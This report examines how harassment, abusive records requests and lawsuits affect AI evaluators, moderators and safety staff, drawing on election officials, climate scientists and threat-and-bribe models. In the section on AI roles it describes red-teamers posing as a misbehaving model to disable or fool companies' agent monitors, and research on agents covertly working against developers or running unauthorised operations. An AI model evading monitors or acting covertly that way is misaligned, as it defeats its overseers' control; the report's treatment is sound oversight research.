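# Harassment of AI safety researchers, moderators and evaluators: its effect on oversight and the protections that help

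## What oversight capacity is and who supplies it

Oversight of artificial intelligence means checking how AI systems and the companies that build them behave. The people who do it test models before release, review material that users and automatic filters flag, investigate accidents, and report or publish what they find. Few people have the skills for it, and their findings can delay a product or embarrass a government.

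Election and public health officials also check, restrict or report on what people do. Some of the people angered by their decisions have responded with threats, published home addresses, abusive lawsuits and official pressure. Targeted harassment means repeated or coordinated hostile acts against a person because of their role, which frighten or burden them instead of engaging with their work. It hurts its targets, but whether it also reduces what their institutions can do is an empirical question. That question is pressing for AI because a single organisation's evaluation team may be smaller than a county election office.

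AI companies relied more on outside evaluators during 2026. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported Senate testimony that about 700 agents took part. By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

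### The five parts

Oversight capacity is what an overseeing body can do in practice. It has five parts: skilled staff, independent judgement, access to the system and related records, legal authority to require action on its findings, and public credibility.

Suppose a team of six has two weeks to find out whether an unreleased model can break into a hospital's network. If the two members who know how to design such tests have quit, the other four will still write a report, but it may well make a dangerous model look safe because their tests were too weak. If the experts stay but the lead author dreads another month of abuse, the team finds the danger and understates it in the summary. If the company provides only the public version of the model, with its safeguards on and no access to its logs, the team can't answer the question it was given. If the team has no authority over the release,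 it can get everything right and the release can still go ahead. And if half the public already thinks the testers are partisans or friends of the company, even a correct finding with legal force leads to a dispute about the testers, and the flaw isn't fixed.

Harassment works on people, so one would expect it to affect staff, judgement and credibility first. Lost skill and poorer judgement are the hardest to see, because a report written by people who have lost skill or nerve looks like any other, while a refused request for access or an ignored warning leaves a trace. Access and authority are probably less exposed, because companies control most access and legislatures grant authority, but a politician who attacks an agency can damage both.

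In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) call an evaluation independent when evaluators use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or the supplier of computing power. Evaluators must also have the means to run and repeat tests, and an institution stable enough to keep testing over time. In the twelve African evaluation projects they examined, groups that designed the tests but didn't control the infrastructure never reached more than partial independence. They acknowledge that their framework leaves out legitimacy and legal protection for auditors. Both belong in an account of harassment, since an evaluator can be independent by their definition and still have no defence against a lawsuit.

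An organization can have one part of oversight capacity without the others. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) points out that regulators can order an evaluation but rarely have the expertise to design it. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had skill and access in a 2026 case, but others held the authority. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, yet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as peripheral to the decision, which came out of a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

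### The AI roles

Government testers work for bodies such as CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before their release. Its testers might build a simulated network for a model to attack, try to get around a model's safeguards, or brief officials on the results. The institute describes its job as testing, research and informing governments, and lists no power to stop a release. NIST says CAISI's recent work includes assessments of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, and a joint exercise with UK AISI. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a statutory basis, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. Smaller countries have narrower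 roles in shared tests. Adan and colleagues found that in a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan staff wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated test data in Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing and analysis.

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its systems or investigate its accidents. The most prominent is METR, a nonprofit. Between March and early November 2026, it published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and summaries of two evaluations of unreleased models, and its president testified to the Senate. Its staff also spent two three-week periods attacking the software that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. At Anthropic, the METR researcher posed as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the monitors would have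 caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. For a broader risk report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

Very few people produce all this. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) cites METR's own figure of about 35 employees and doubts that more than a tiny fraction work directly on evaluations. Money is less scarce than it was, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But Beth Barnes of METR, quoted in *The situation we are in*, calls evaluators "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development and says they struggle to run all the assessments that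 companies and governments request.

Companies give outside evaluators access on different terms. *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood*, a Ukrainian article by Syzov (2026), describes the terms at Anthropic, where six METR employees now work with company laptops and office space. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. At OpenAI, a six-person team from the evaluator Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently.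 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the arrangement but judges that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that there is no common standard yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Critics dispute whether METR's judgement is independent. Gyges points to METR's social ties with AI company staff, which METR discloses, to the free model usage it accepts from the companies, and to Anthropic's freedom to end the arrangement at any time. Some White House officials and AI executives also regard the existing evaluators as too close to the leading companies. METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and the companies say that the field has always been small and that people who have worked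 in it are best placed to judge the models. Curi (2026) reports both sides in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. These objections concern real conflicts of interest, and evaluators should answer them. They can also damage an evaluator's credibility without any harassment, so researchers need to rule them out before attributing a loss of public trust to harassment.

Safety staff inside the companies can observe the models most closely. Most expertise in the safety of frontier models, the most capable ones, is in these companies, according to Fortune (2026). Safety staff test models during training, follow up alarms from monitoring software and write the risk reports that outsiders review. The organisation they check also pays them, so the pressure they have most reason to fear may come from a manager. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told the Senate that he had resigned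 partly to "speak more freely about the industry" (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

Contracted moderators and red-teamers do the high-volume work. Moderators read conversations or view images and decide whether each breaks the rules. Red-teamers are paid to provoke failures by writing prompts meant to draw out weapons instructions, abuse or private data. Many in both groups work for outsourcing firms under confidentiality clauses. Adan and colleagues note that workers in the Global South do much of this kind of labour, including annotation, and have little control over how it is used. A contractor who finds something alarming can usually tell only a supervisor.

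Watchdog groups have no inside access. Their staff read public records, company disclosures and leaks, draft complaints, go to court and brief lawmakers. On 29 September 2026 one of them, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", Liu reports. Groups like this depend on their credibility, and a costly lawsuit against them could use up a year's budget.

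### Four occupations with a longer record

AI oversight is too new to have produced much data on what harassment does to it. Four older occupations have produced more.

Election officials register voters, run polling places, count ballots and certify results. They anger losing candidates and their supporters, and some of the resulting challenges are proper, since recounts and observers exist for that purpose. Like AI testers, these officials follow technical procedures that most people cannot check, and their work is worth little if nobody believes the result. Unlike testers, they have statutory powers and a fixed calendar, and thousands of local offices do much the same job, so researchers can compare offices that received threats with offices that did not.

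Public health officials track disease, advise the public and, in an emergency, close schools and businesses or order quarantines. The owners, parents and congregations affected object, often with reason, because closures did damage during the COVID-19 pandemic and official advice changed more than once. Like people who work on AI safety, health officials warn of harm that has not yet happened, on incomplete evidence, and a warning that prevents the harm can look like a false alarm. But an evaluator's report might anger fewer people, because it constrains a company at most, while a health order binds ordinary people directly.

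Disinformation researchers trace false or manipulated stories online and publish what they find. They have no formal authority, but platforms and governments have acted on their work. People whose posts are labeled or removed resent them, and critics argue that some of these researchers helped officials pressure platforms to suppress lawful speech. They are the closest match to third-party evaluators in working conditions, because both work in small teams, depend on grants for funding and on companies for data, and face persistent accusations of bias. The comparison is weaker on subject matter, because evaluators measure a product, while disinformation researchers study what citizens say, which drew them into a constitutional dispute about free speech.

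Content moderators decide whether posts, pictures and videos stay on a platform. They anger users whose material they remove and users whose complaints they reject, and they review so much material that they make many mistakes. Their work closely resembles that of contract workers in AI oversight, who also often review disturbing material for an outsourcing firm, but it has little in common with a METR researcher's. The material itself makes moderators ill, so their illness is weak evidence of harm from harassment unless a study separates the two causes.

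### The claim in five premises

This report tests the claim that harassment weakens AI oversight and that protecting the people who provide oversight would prevent some of that loss. The claim depends on five premises, each of which could be false.

1. Harassment is common in oversight roles. Surveys with high response rates would refute this if they found that such staff suffer no more of it than people in other public-facing jobs. A survey that mostly people with a grievance answered could not settle it either way.
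2. Harassment makes people leave, fall ill, go quiet or decide differently. The contrary evidence would come from following staff over several years and finding that those who received threats quit, took sick leave, published and ruled just as their colleagues did, after allowing for pay, workload and age.
3. Those losses reduce what the institution delivers. If offices that lost many experienced people went on to meet their deadlines and make no more errors than before, because replacements learned quickly or written procedures carried the load, this premise would fail even with the other two intact.
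4. AI roles share the features that matter. Against this would count evidence that hostility lands on chief executives and passes over testers, that AI overseers are easy to replace, or that contract terms and employers silence them far more often than strangers do.
5. Protections can reduce the loss. A measure fails if places that adopted it lost as many people, and as much work, as similar places that did not. It also fails if it keeps staff safe by taking away something oversight needs, as anonymity might if readers stopped trusting reports without names on them.

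The size of the effect matters too, and it depends on both how many people harassment reaches and how many of them leave. If, purely for illustration, harassment reached a third of a 35-person organisation and one in ten of those people left because of it, the organisation would lose about one person. A large public agency with trained deputies could absorb that loss. A six-person team inside an AI company would lose a sixth of its members, and perhaps the only one who knows how to fool a monitor. Harassment would still be only one of several things that reduce oversight capacity. The complaints Gyges and Barnes make about METR concern conflicts of interest, too few staff and too little power, and they would all apply even if nobody had ever threatened an evaluator.

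## What counts as targeted harassment

Measured rates of harassment depend on how a survey words the question. The *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), from the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, showed respondents pop-up definitions of harassment, abuse and threat. Harassment meant persistent and unwelcome conduct, for example stalking, that leaves someone distressed, afraid or uncomfortable. Abuse meant "demeaning, derogatory, or offensive comments, gestures, or actions" that upset or humiliate. A threat was an explicit or implicit expression of intent to harm someone, or people associated with them, that implied "imminent risk to a person's well-being and safety". Under these definitions, 32 percent of the officials had experienced at least one of the three because of their job.

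The definitions are broad, but they also leave gaps. A single rude remark is enough for abuse, and discomfort is enough for harassment, so a reporter who keeps calling about a miscounted precinct might qualify, whether or not the reporter is right. But if 500 people each send one hostile email, none of them may count as persistent. A lawsuit or a demand for ten years of correspondence doesn't fit easily under any of the three terms, and neither does publishing an official's home address, unless the official takes it as an implied threat.

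Targeted harassment, defined earlier as repeated or coordinated hostile acts that impose fear or cost, covers more of these cases. "Coordinated" covers the 500 emails, and "cost" covers lawsuits and paperwork. A long, rude and repeated attack on a report's statistics does not count, as long as it keeps to the statistics. A single death threat is neither repeated nor coordinated, so a strict reading would exclude it, but it has to count because one credible threat can make a person quit.

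### Crowds that need no instructions

Harassment can be coordinated without anyone planning it. Networked harassment usually starts with an accusation of immoral behavior. An account with a large following repeats the accusation and names the person. Followers, most of whom know nothing else about the case, then write to the target individually. Each may see their message as a deserved rebuke, but the target gets hundreds within days. The accusation also tends to grow as it spreads, because followers add supposed evidence of their own.

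The anti-hate organisation ADL uses the term "stochastic harassment" for cases where someone's posts will probably lead some followers to harass a target, though nobody can say which ones. In one of its examples, two prominent users linked resignations from Twitter's safety advisory council to a conspiracy theory about child sexual abuse material. Neither threatened anyone, but other users then harassed the former council members in public replies and private messages.

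It is hard to assign blame in such cases, because a popular critic who names a bad paper's author can set off the same sequence without meaning to, and the criticism may be correct. It seems fair to hold the critic responsible for posting contact details, urging followers to get in touch, or staying silent after learning that followers are sending threats.

### The forms and what they cost

| Form | Usual sender | Cost to the sender | Cost to the target |
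| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threats: stated or implied intent to do harm | Strangers, often anonymous | One message; prosecution if police trace it | Fear, and time spent on police reports and security |
| Doxxing: publishing private details, such as a home address, so that others can reach someone | Strangers or activists | A short online search | Visitors and calls at home; weeks of removing data |
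| Swatting: a false emergency call that sends armed police to someone's home | A caller who has the address | One call; serious charges if caught | A raid in which someone could die |
| Mass complaints to an employer, regulator or platform | Followers of a campaign | A copied form letter | Investigations, and suspicion that may outlast them |
| Open-records requests for documents that a public body holds | Companies, campaigners, bloggers | An email, sometimes a fee | Hours to months of searching; private discussions made public |
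| SLAPPs: lawsuits brought mainly to burden a critic with cost | Companies and wealthy individuals | Lawyers' fees, sometimes the target's too | Lawyers' fees and long uncertainty, even after a win |
| Subpoenas: legally binding demands for evidence | Litigants, prosecutors, legislators | Little for an official, lawyers' fees for a company | Legal advice, lost confidentiality, penalties for refusal |
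| Official sanctions, such as a visa ban or a withdrawn grant | Governments | Little, beyond political risk | Loss of income, travel or a whole programme |

The anonymous forms of harassment take little effort, so one angry person can use them against many targets. *What To Do If You’ve Been Doxed Or Placed On A Watchlist*, a guide from the writers' organisation PEN America, says the harassment after a doxxing is usually most intense for three to seven days, though it can flare up again later. Getting an address off the sites of companies that sell personal data may take four to six weeks. The guide suggests that people who feel unsafe consider leaving home for a while, file a police report for each frightening threat, and warn the police that a swatting call may come. It also suggests saving each abusive message with its sender and date.

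Legal harassment takes more money or authority than other forms, and someone usually has to sign for it, but a law firm can sign and keep its client's name out. *Freedom to Bully* (Halpern, 2015), a report for the advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes the case of Deborah Swackhamer, an environmental chemist at the University of Minnesota. In the 1990s she was studying why toxaphene, a toxic chemical that paper mills might produce, had turned up in the Great Lakes. Lawyers asked the university for 15 years of her unpublished data, class notes, purchase records and telephone records. She had to check each page, and the boxes filled a conference room. The requests stopped as soon as a Minneapolis newspaper published an investigation, and nobody ever found out who had paid for them. Swackhamer continued her research, which eventually cleared the paper industry.

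### Criticism, inquiry, protest and retaliation

Criticism addresses the work, and it can be harsh or unfair without becoming harassment. Reporting on conflicts of interest is harder to classify because it has to be about the person. In the 1980s the *Denver Post* investigated allegations that Saudi Arabia had made improper payments to staff and regents of the University of Colorado. The university tried to withhold dozens of documents, but the newspaper won in court. Halpern, who mostly writes about abuses of records law, calls records requests like the newspaper's entirely appropriate. Questions about METR's ties to AI companies are also appropriate, since such ties could affect its evaluators' conclusions.

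Legislatures need the power to compel evidence, including from researchers, but it is difficult to decide how far into the research that power should reach. FIRE's *Statement on congressional letters and subpoenas to researchers studying ‘misinformation’* accepts that Congress may sometimes demand information from academics, but objects to a House subpoena that covered the Stanford Internet Observatory's scholarship itself. FIRE, a free-speech group, objected even though it also opposes government efforts to label misinformation. Its statement cites *Sweezy v. New Hampshire*, a 1957 Supreme Court case, for the principle that politicians should stay out of a university's intellectual life unless their reasons are "exigent and obviously compelling". According to the environmental journalists' society SEJ, the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA made a similar distinction in 2015 when it refused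 to give a House committee its scientists' emails about their research.

When a protest moves from a company's offices to an employee's house, it shifts from addressing an institution to putting pressure on one person and whoever else lives there.

Retaliation is punishment of a worker by an employer or client for a report or finding. It needs a different remedy from harassment by strangers, because a worker who loses a job over a finding must rely on employment law and the police can't help. But an outsider can also act against a worker through the employer. In 1991 Paul Fischer of the Medical College of Georgia published research showing that six-year-olds recognised the cigarette mascot Joe Camel as often as the Disney Channel logo. The tobacco company R.J. Reynolds subpoenaed his records, including the children's names and telephone numbers. After a court threw out the subpoena, the company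 tried again under the state's open-records law. Fischer resisted, so his college sued him for the documents, won, and sent them to the company. Halpern reports that he gave up his tenured post and opened a family medical practice.

### Five questions

The following questions sort most cases.

1. Is the aim the work or the person? This means what the act is directed at, whatever the sender privately feels. A request for a test's raw results is directed at the work. So is a question about funding, if the money could have influenced the findings. Trawling through old messages for something embarrassing is directed at the person.
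2. Can anyone check the charge? "The evaluators left out the runs in which the model failed" is a charge that records can confirm or refute. "The evaluators are corrupt", with no payment or payer specified, is not.
3. Is the demand proportionate? After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, scientists from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution gave BP 50,000 pages of data and methods behind their estimate of the flow. That should have been enough to check the estimate. BP went to court for more than 3,000 of their confidential emails as well.
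4. Does it invite others to make contact? Publishing a critique doesn't. Publishing it with the author's mobile number does.
5. Does it stop once answered? A sceptic who receives the data and then argues about the data has accepted the answer. One who receives the data and at once demands the emails may be after something else.

A threat, or an invitation to visit someone's home, is enough to count as targeted harassment, whatever the answers to the other questions. Otherwise, those answers have to be weighed together, and persistence counts against the sender only if the target actually answered the sender.

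Motive isn't on the list because outsiders can rarely establish it. British information law doesn't always require it either. As Information Rights and Wrongs' *Is an FOI request from an investigative journalist ever vexatious?* (2015) explains, a tribunal held in 2012 that a request may be so oppressive in the time and resources it demands that a public body can refuse it as "vexatious", even if the sender means well. Because a request can be refused for the workload alone, a lawful refusal doesn't prove harassment.

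### Records requests to climate scientists

Open-records laws let people request documents held by public bodies. They cover state universities and government AI testers such as CAISI and UK AISI, but generally not a private nonprofit such as METR. Climate scientists have been fighting over such requests for about two decades, and both sides have serious arguments.

The case for accountability is strongest at the University of East Anglia. Its Climatic Research Unit, which had three full-time academic staff, compiled a widely used record of global temperature, and outsiders who doubted the record wanted the weather-station data. In 2005 the unit's Phil Jones wrote that if two of them ever heard about Britain's new freedom of information law, "I think I'll delete the file rather than send to anyone". In 2008 he asked a colleague to delete emails about a United Nations climate report, weeks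 after a member of the public had requested correspondence on it. These messages became public in 2009 after a hacker obtained them.

By then a campaign had begun. The unit had received four requests in 2007 and two in 2008, but in July 2009 it received 61, nearly all within five days. According to Skeptical Science's *Climategate*, an independent review led by Sir Muir Russell found that one sender had left in the template's instruction to insert "5 or so countries" that nobody had asked about yet. The review concluded that such campaigns can overwhelm a small research unit.

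British MPs were less sympathetic. In *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010), a House of Commons committee found a "culture of withholding information" from people the unit thought hostile, and said it was not surprised that the requests had multiplied. Lord Lawson, a prominent sceptic, had told the committee that the refusals caused the flood of requests. The former information commissioner, Richard Thomas, didn't think 61 requests was a "huge number". The MPs saw prima facie evidence that the unit had broken the law, but nobody had fully investigated and the six-month limit for prosecution had passed. They did not think that Jones had tried to subvert peer review. Inside Climate News' *Hacked Email Scientists Exonerated of Misconduct for a Third Time* reports that the Russell review also had no doubts about the scientists' rigour and honesty, but criticised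 them as unhelpful over legitimate requests.

The early requests for data pass the five questions easily, because they were directed at the research and the unit resisted them. The 2008 request for correspondence sought private discussions, but only emails about one chapter of the climate report. The July campaign does worse, because its organisers recruited others to add to the unit's workload. But they asked for the same data, and for the confidentiality agreements the unit had cited as its reason for withholding some of it. The requests were legitimate, but there were abusively many of them, and publishing the data and agreements earlier would probably have prevented much of the campaign.

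The argument that information requests are used to harass scientists rests on other episodes. In Australia, one organisation sent the federal climate department more than 750 requests, over 95 percent of all it received, and each would have taken nearly 40 hours to process. Paul Nurse, then president of the Royal Society, complained that some requesters wanted unpublished drafts with notes explaining every change between versions, according to Physics Today's *Freedom of information requests used to harass scientists* (2011). In Virginia, the American Tradition Institute asked for any "logbooks" kept by Rodney Dyer, a geneticist who used published climate data to reconstruct extinct habitats. His university told him to come back from sabbatical to deal with the request, and he spent close to 100 hours on it, Halpern reports.

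The same institute, later renamed the Energy & Environment Legal Institute, pursued two climate scientists at the University of Arizona, Malcolm Hughes and Jonathan Overpeck. *Energy & Environment Legal Institute v. Arizona Board of Regents*, a case summary by the American Association of University Professors, quotes the institute's counsel as wanting to "put false science on trial". The institute also vowed to "keep peppering universities around the country with similar requests". It sought 13 years of emails. Hughes testified that he spent ten weeks going through his, and lost a summer of research and a grant that expired. Overpeck spent six weeks and couldn't use his sabbatical. These figures come from Weather Underground's *Court Forces University of Arizona to Release Climate Scientists’ Traditionally Confidential Emails* (2018), whose author sits on the board of a legal defence fund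 for climate scientists, but the two men gave them in testimony. The Arizona request was disproportionate, and the vow to keep going suggests that no answer would have satisfied the institute.

Environmental campaigners have made similar requests. In 2009 Greenpeace asked the University of Virginia for a list of grants and all correspondence on many subjects to and from two academics who rejected the consensus on climate change. The university estimated the cost at $4,000, and Greenpeace eventually dropped the request. It was about as broad as the climate sceptics' requests, and the main difference is that Greenpeace didn't spend years in court over it. FIRE objected both to the sceptics' requests and to a student environmental group's request for a professor's emails at the University of Kansas.

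Courts have reached opposite results on demands for researchers' records. In 2010, Virginia's attorney general, Ken Cuccinelli, used an anti-fraud law to demand records on Michael Mann, a climate scientist who had worked at the University of Virginia. The state's Supreme Court rejected the demands in 2012. The American Tradition Institute had filed a records request for much the same material in 2011. The university released about 1,000 documents and withheld another 12,000, according to Courthouse News. In 2014, the court let the university withhold them, reasoning that disclosure could damage research, recruitment and free thought.

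The Reporters Committee and 17 media organisations had opposed the university. According to the committee's *Va. high court clarifies FOIA exemption, redaction fee issues*, they argued that the lower court's reading of the exemption for "proprietary" records would cover any university record. The Supreme Court kept the broad definition but told courts to apply the exemption narrowly. It also allowed public bodies to charge requesters for the time spent checking documents for exempt material. The fee makes speculative requests more expensive, but local newspapers have to pay it too.

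In Arizona the scientists lost. A trial judge ruled in 2016 that the possible chilling effect, meaning that people give up lawful work or speech for fear of the consequences, did not outweigh the presumption in favour of disclosure. An appeals court reversed that decision in September 2017. Two months later the trial court again ordered the emails' release, because their subject matter had already become public. The state's Supreme Court refused to halt the release in August 2018, seven years after the original request, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Energy & Environment Legal Institute v. Arizona Board of Regents*. The courts in both states were applying the wording of their own records laws and did not have to decide whether the requests were harassment.

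### When "harassment" is an excuse

Some journalists think nobody should try to separate harassment from legitimate scrutiny. According to a rebuttal from the Genetic Literacy Project, *Union of Concerned Scientists joins criticism of USRTK, PLoS*, Paul Thacker and Charles Seife argued that harassment is worth tolerating for the sake of transparency. The journalism review CJR accepts that some people abuse records laws, but doubts that anyone can screen them out without damaging the laws for everybody else. The worry is that institutions will call any unwelcome question harassment, and some have done roughly that.

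Queen Mary University of London ran the PACE trial, which compared treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome in 640 patients and published controversial results. In March 2014 a member of the public, Alem Matthees, asked for a spreadsheet of anonymised scores with one row per participant. The university refused, and the information regulator, ICO (2015), ordered it to hand over the data. On appeal, the university argued that hostile activists might act as "motivated intruders" and work out who the patients were, according to Stevens & Bolton's *Disclosure of clinical trial data ordered*. The IPKat (2016), a law blog, reports that the tribunal's majority found too little evidence for the university's arguments and a strong public interest in release. Even if some activists had behaved badly, that was a poor reason to refuse Matthees's request for one table about the work, which other people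 could use to check the trial's conclusions.

Other decisions on the same trial favoured the university. Information Rights and Wrongs' *Academic Freedom and FOI* (2013) reports that a tribunal let it withhold the minutes of the trial's committees that year. In ICO (2016), the regulator agreed that the university could refuse another person's request for the trial's fitness data as vexatious. The first decision protects researchers' ability to disagree candidly. The second is harder to defend on the wording of the request alone, because the person wanted summary figures such as the mean. The regulator also considered the requester and the context, and critics are right to be suspicious of this because a judgement about context can turn into a judgement about which critics deserve an answer.

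The objection is right when an institution uses the hostility of some critics to avoid a question it could answer, or treats everyone who asks as part of one mob. It is much weaker when the requester already has the data and wants the private correspondence too. Thomas advised public bodies to publish, before anyone asks, whatever they have no good reason to withhold. That wouldn't stop every hostile request. Dyer generally released his raw data before publishing a paper, and people still demanded his logbooks. But because his data were already public, it was much easier to see that they wanted something else.

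## How threats change who serves and what they decide

Deborah Swackhamer kept studying toxaphene after the demands for her records, while Paul Fischer gave up his tenured post. Two cases are too few to establish which response is more common, and neither is evidence of how such stories affect people still choosing a career. Economists and legal scholars have studied both questions, mostly among politicians and ordinary internet users.

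### Bribes and threats

Colombian drug cartels used to ask judges and officials "Plata o plomo?" (silver or lead), meaning a bribe or a bullet. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) builds a mathematical model of political influence from that choice. Punishment in the model can be violence, a lawsuit or a smear campaign.

People in the model first decide whether to seek public office, and whoever gets the job then deals with a pressure group. It is easier to begin with the dealings. The official earns a wage *w*. The group wants a favour, offers a bribe *b* for it, and threatens a punishment *p* if the official refuses. Doing the favour costs the official *c*, which covers a bad conscience, the trouble of keeping the deal secret and the risk of getting caught. An official who accepts ends up with *w + b − c*, and one who refuses ends up with *w − p*. The official therefore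 complies if

*w + b − c ≥ w − p*, or more simply *b ≥ c − p*.

Each dollar of threatened harm reduces the bribe the group must pay by a dollar. A group that decides to apply pressure sets the bribe *b* and the threatened harm *p* so that *b + p = c*, because anything more would be wasted. It uses both because, under the model's assumptions, a very small bribe or threat costs almost nothing to deliver and each further increase costs more than the last. Some officials always refuse, because they are incorruptible or someone is watching them.

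The model assumes that private employers pay people according to their ability, *a*, so a person applies for office only if the job's value, *V*, is at least as high (*a ≤ V*). If the recruiter picks the ablest applicant, the official's ability equals *V*. When the group can only bribe, it pays just enough to cover *c*, the official's cost of complying, so *V* equals the wage, *w*. Once the group can also threaten a punishment, *p*, an official who refuses gets *w − p*. One who complies gets a smaller bribe, *c − p*, and still bears the cost *c*, which also leaves *w − p*. Office is now worth less to honest and corrupt officials alike, so the ablest people no longer apply. Threats therefore also lower the quality of the people who make decisions, which bribes alone do not do.

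If threats become easier to make, the group threatens more and bribes less, and groups with less at stake also start to find pressure worthwhile. Both changes make office less attractive. This is worrying because an anonymous message takes almost no effort to send. Even threats of violence can take little effort if a few attacks make the rest believable. In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla movement, demanded that 463 mayors resign. Dal Bó and colleagues report that two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 of the 463 had resigned.

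### An evaluator with bad news

Suppose an evaluator who earns $150,000 a year finds that a new model gives dangerous help to hackers, and the developer wants the finding left out of the report. Leaving it out would cost the evaluator the equivalent of $40,000 in self-respect and risk to reputation, so without threats the developer would have to offer something worth $40,000, perhaps a consulting contract. But if publishing brings a one-in-ten chance of a lawsuit that would cost the evaluator $300,000, the expected loss from publishing is $30,000, and a contract worth $10,000 is enough to cover the difference. These figures are invented. The table varies the threat and keeps everything else the same.

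| Expected punishment for publishing | Bribe needed for silence | What the job is worth, whichever the evaluator chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $40,000 | $150,000 |
| $10,000 | $30,000 | $140,000 |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $120,000 |
| $40,000 | $0 | $110,000 |

With the $30,000 threat, someone who could earn $130,000 elsewhere no longer wants the job. A $30,000 raise would make that person want it again. The raise would not make the current evaluator more likely to publish, because the evaluator earns the same wage either way, so it cancels out of the inequality.

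The wage does matter in an extension of the model by Dal Bó and colleagues, in which officials who take bribes can lose their jobs, because well-paid officials have more to lose. Pulejo and Querubín (2023), in *Plata y Plomo*, found that better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, and that criminals responded with more violence. Higher pay changed how politicians in office behaved rather than attracting better ones. A rise in attacks can therefore mean overseers have become harder to influence, so a count of threats is a poor measure of how much oversight has suffered.

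Online harassment fits the model only partly. The model has a single group that makes a clear demand and leaves the official alone if it gets its way, whereas a crowd of strangers can't promise to stop. If the crowd will abuse the evaluator whatever the report says, the evaluator has no reason to change what it says. The abuse still makes the job less attractive, so fewer good people will want it. If the crowd attacks only those who publish bad news, and offers nothing for silence, an evaluator keeps quiet when *p* is at least as large as *c*, so those who mind least about burying a finding give in first.

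The damage can also compound. Dal Bó and colleagues show that if weak officials enforce the law badly, threats become easier to make, office becomes less attractive and the next officials are weaker still. Something similar could happen to an evaluation team. If its best people leave and its reports contain more mistakes, the next accusation of incompetence will be easier to believe.

Higher pay is one remedy, but it could get very expensive if the threats are violent, and making it harder to threaten people may be cheaper. Legal immunity is another. In the model, it reduces corruption where courts are bad at throwing out false charges, but increases it where courts are good at catching people who take bribes.

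### Murdered politicians in southern Italy

The best causal evidence on who seeks office after an attack comes from an extreme case, the murder of local politicians in Italy. A parliamentary inquiry counted 132 such murders between 1975 and 2011 and linked 97 of them to organised crime. *Strike One to Educate One Hundred* (Daniele, 2015) used these murders to test whether violence lowers the ability of the people who enter politics, measured by years of schooling. The schooling records begin in 1985, which left 43 murders to study. The study covers about 1,350 municipalities in Sicily, Calabria and Campania up to 2012.

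Daniele looked at people elected for the first time, who had not been in office when the murder happened and could still have chosen another career. The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in newcomers' schooling in towns that had a murder and subtracts the change over the same years in towns that didn't. This removes lasting differences between towns and trends that affected all of them, such as the general rise in education.

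After a murder, newcomers to office had 1.2 to 1.5 fewer years of schooling, depending on what else the analysis controlled for, against an average of about 13 years. This was a large drop, equal to 40 to 50 percent of a standard deviation. It was biggest at the first election after the murder but still visible at the second. Among all elected politicians, most of whom had held office before, schooling fell by only 0.4 to 0.5 years.

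Newcomers in neighbouring towns also had 0.4 to 0.5 fewer years of schooling, although this result is weaker, significant only at the 10 percent level. If it is real, an attack can deter people who have not been threatened themselves. That would matter a great deal in AI evaluation, a field so small that most people in it would hear about a serious attack on a colleague.

Daniele checked some other explanations and found that newcomers' schooling was not already falling before the murders. The murders also didn't change which kind of party won, so a swing among voters probably wasn't the cause. But the data cover only the winners, so they can't show directly that educated people refused to stand. The figures might look much the same if the mafia had used the murders to install its own candidates.

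The evidence also comes from few cases, since only about 65 of the nearly 7,000 town elections in the data took place in the ten years after a murder. When Daniele compared only towns that had a murder, the estimated drop was slightly larger, but with 138 observations it was not statistically significant. Schooling is also a rough measure of ability. And a mafia killing is so much worse than a week of hate mail that the size of the effect can't be applied to AI evaluators. I think the study is decent evidence that serious violence changes who serves, but very weak evidence about milder harassment.

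Pay and working hours also affect who takes a post. Caria, Cerina and Nieddu (2022), in *Choosing not to lead*, found that higher pay brought better-educated people onto Italian councils and into local executives, but not into the mayor's office. Their explanation is that well-educated councillors avoid the mayor's job, despite its better pay, because it is full-time.

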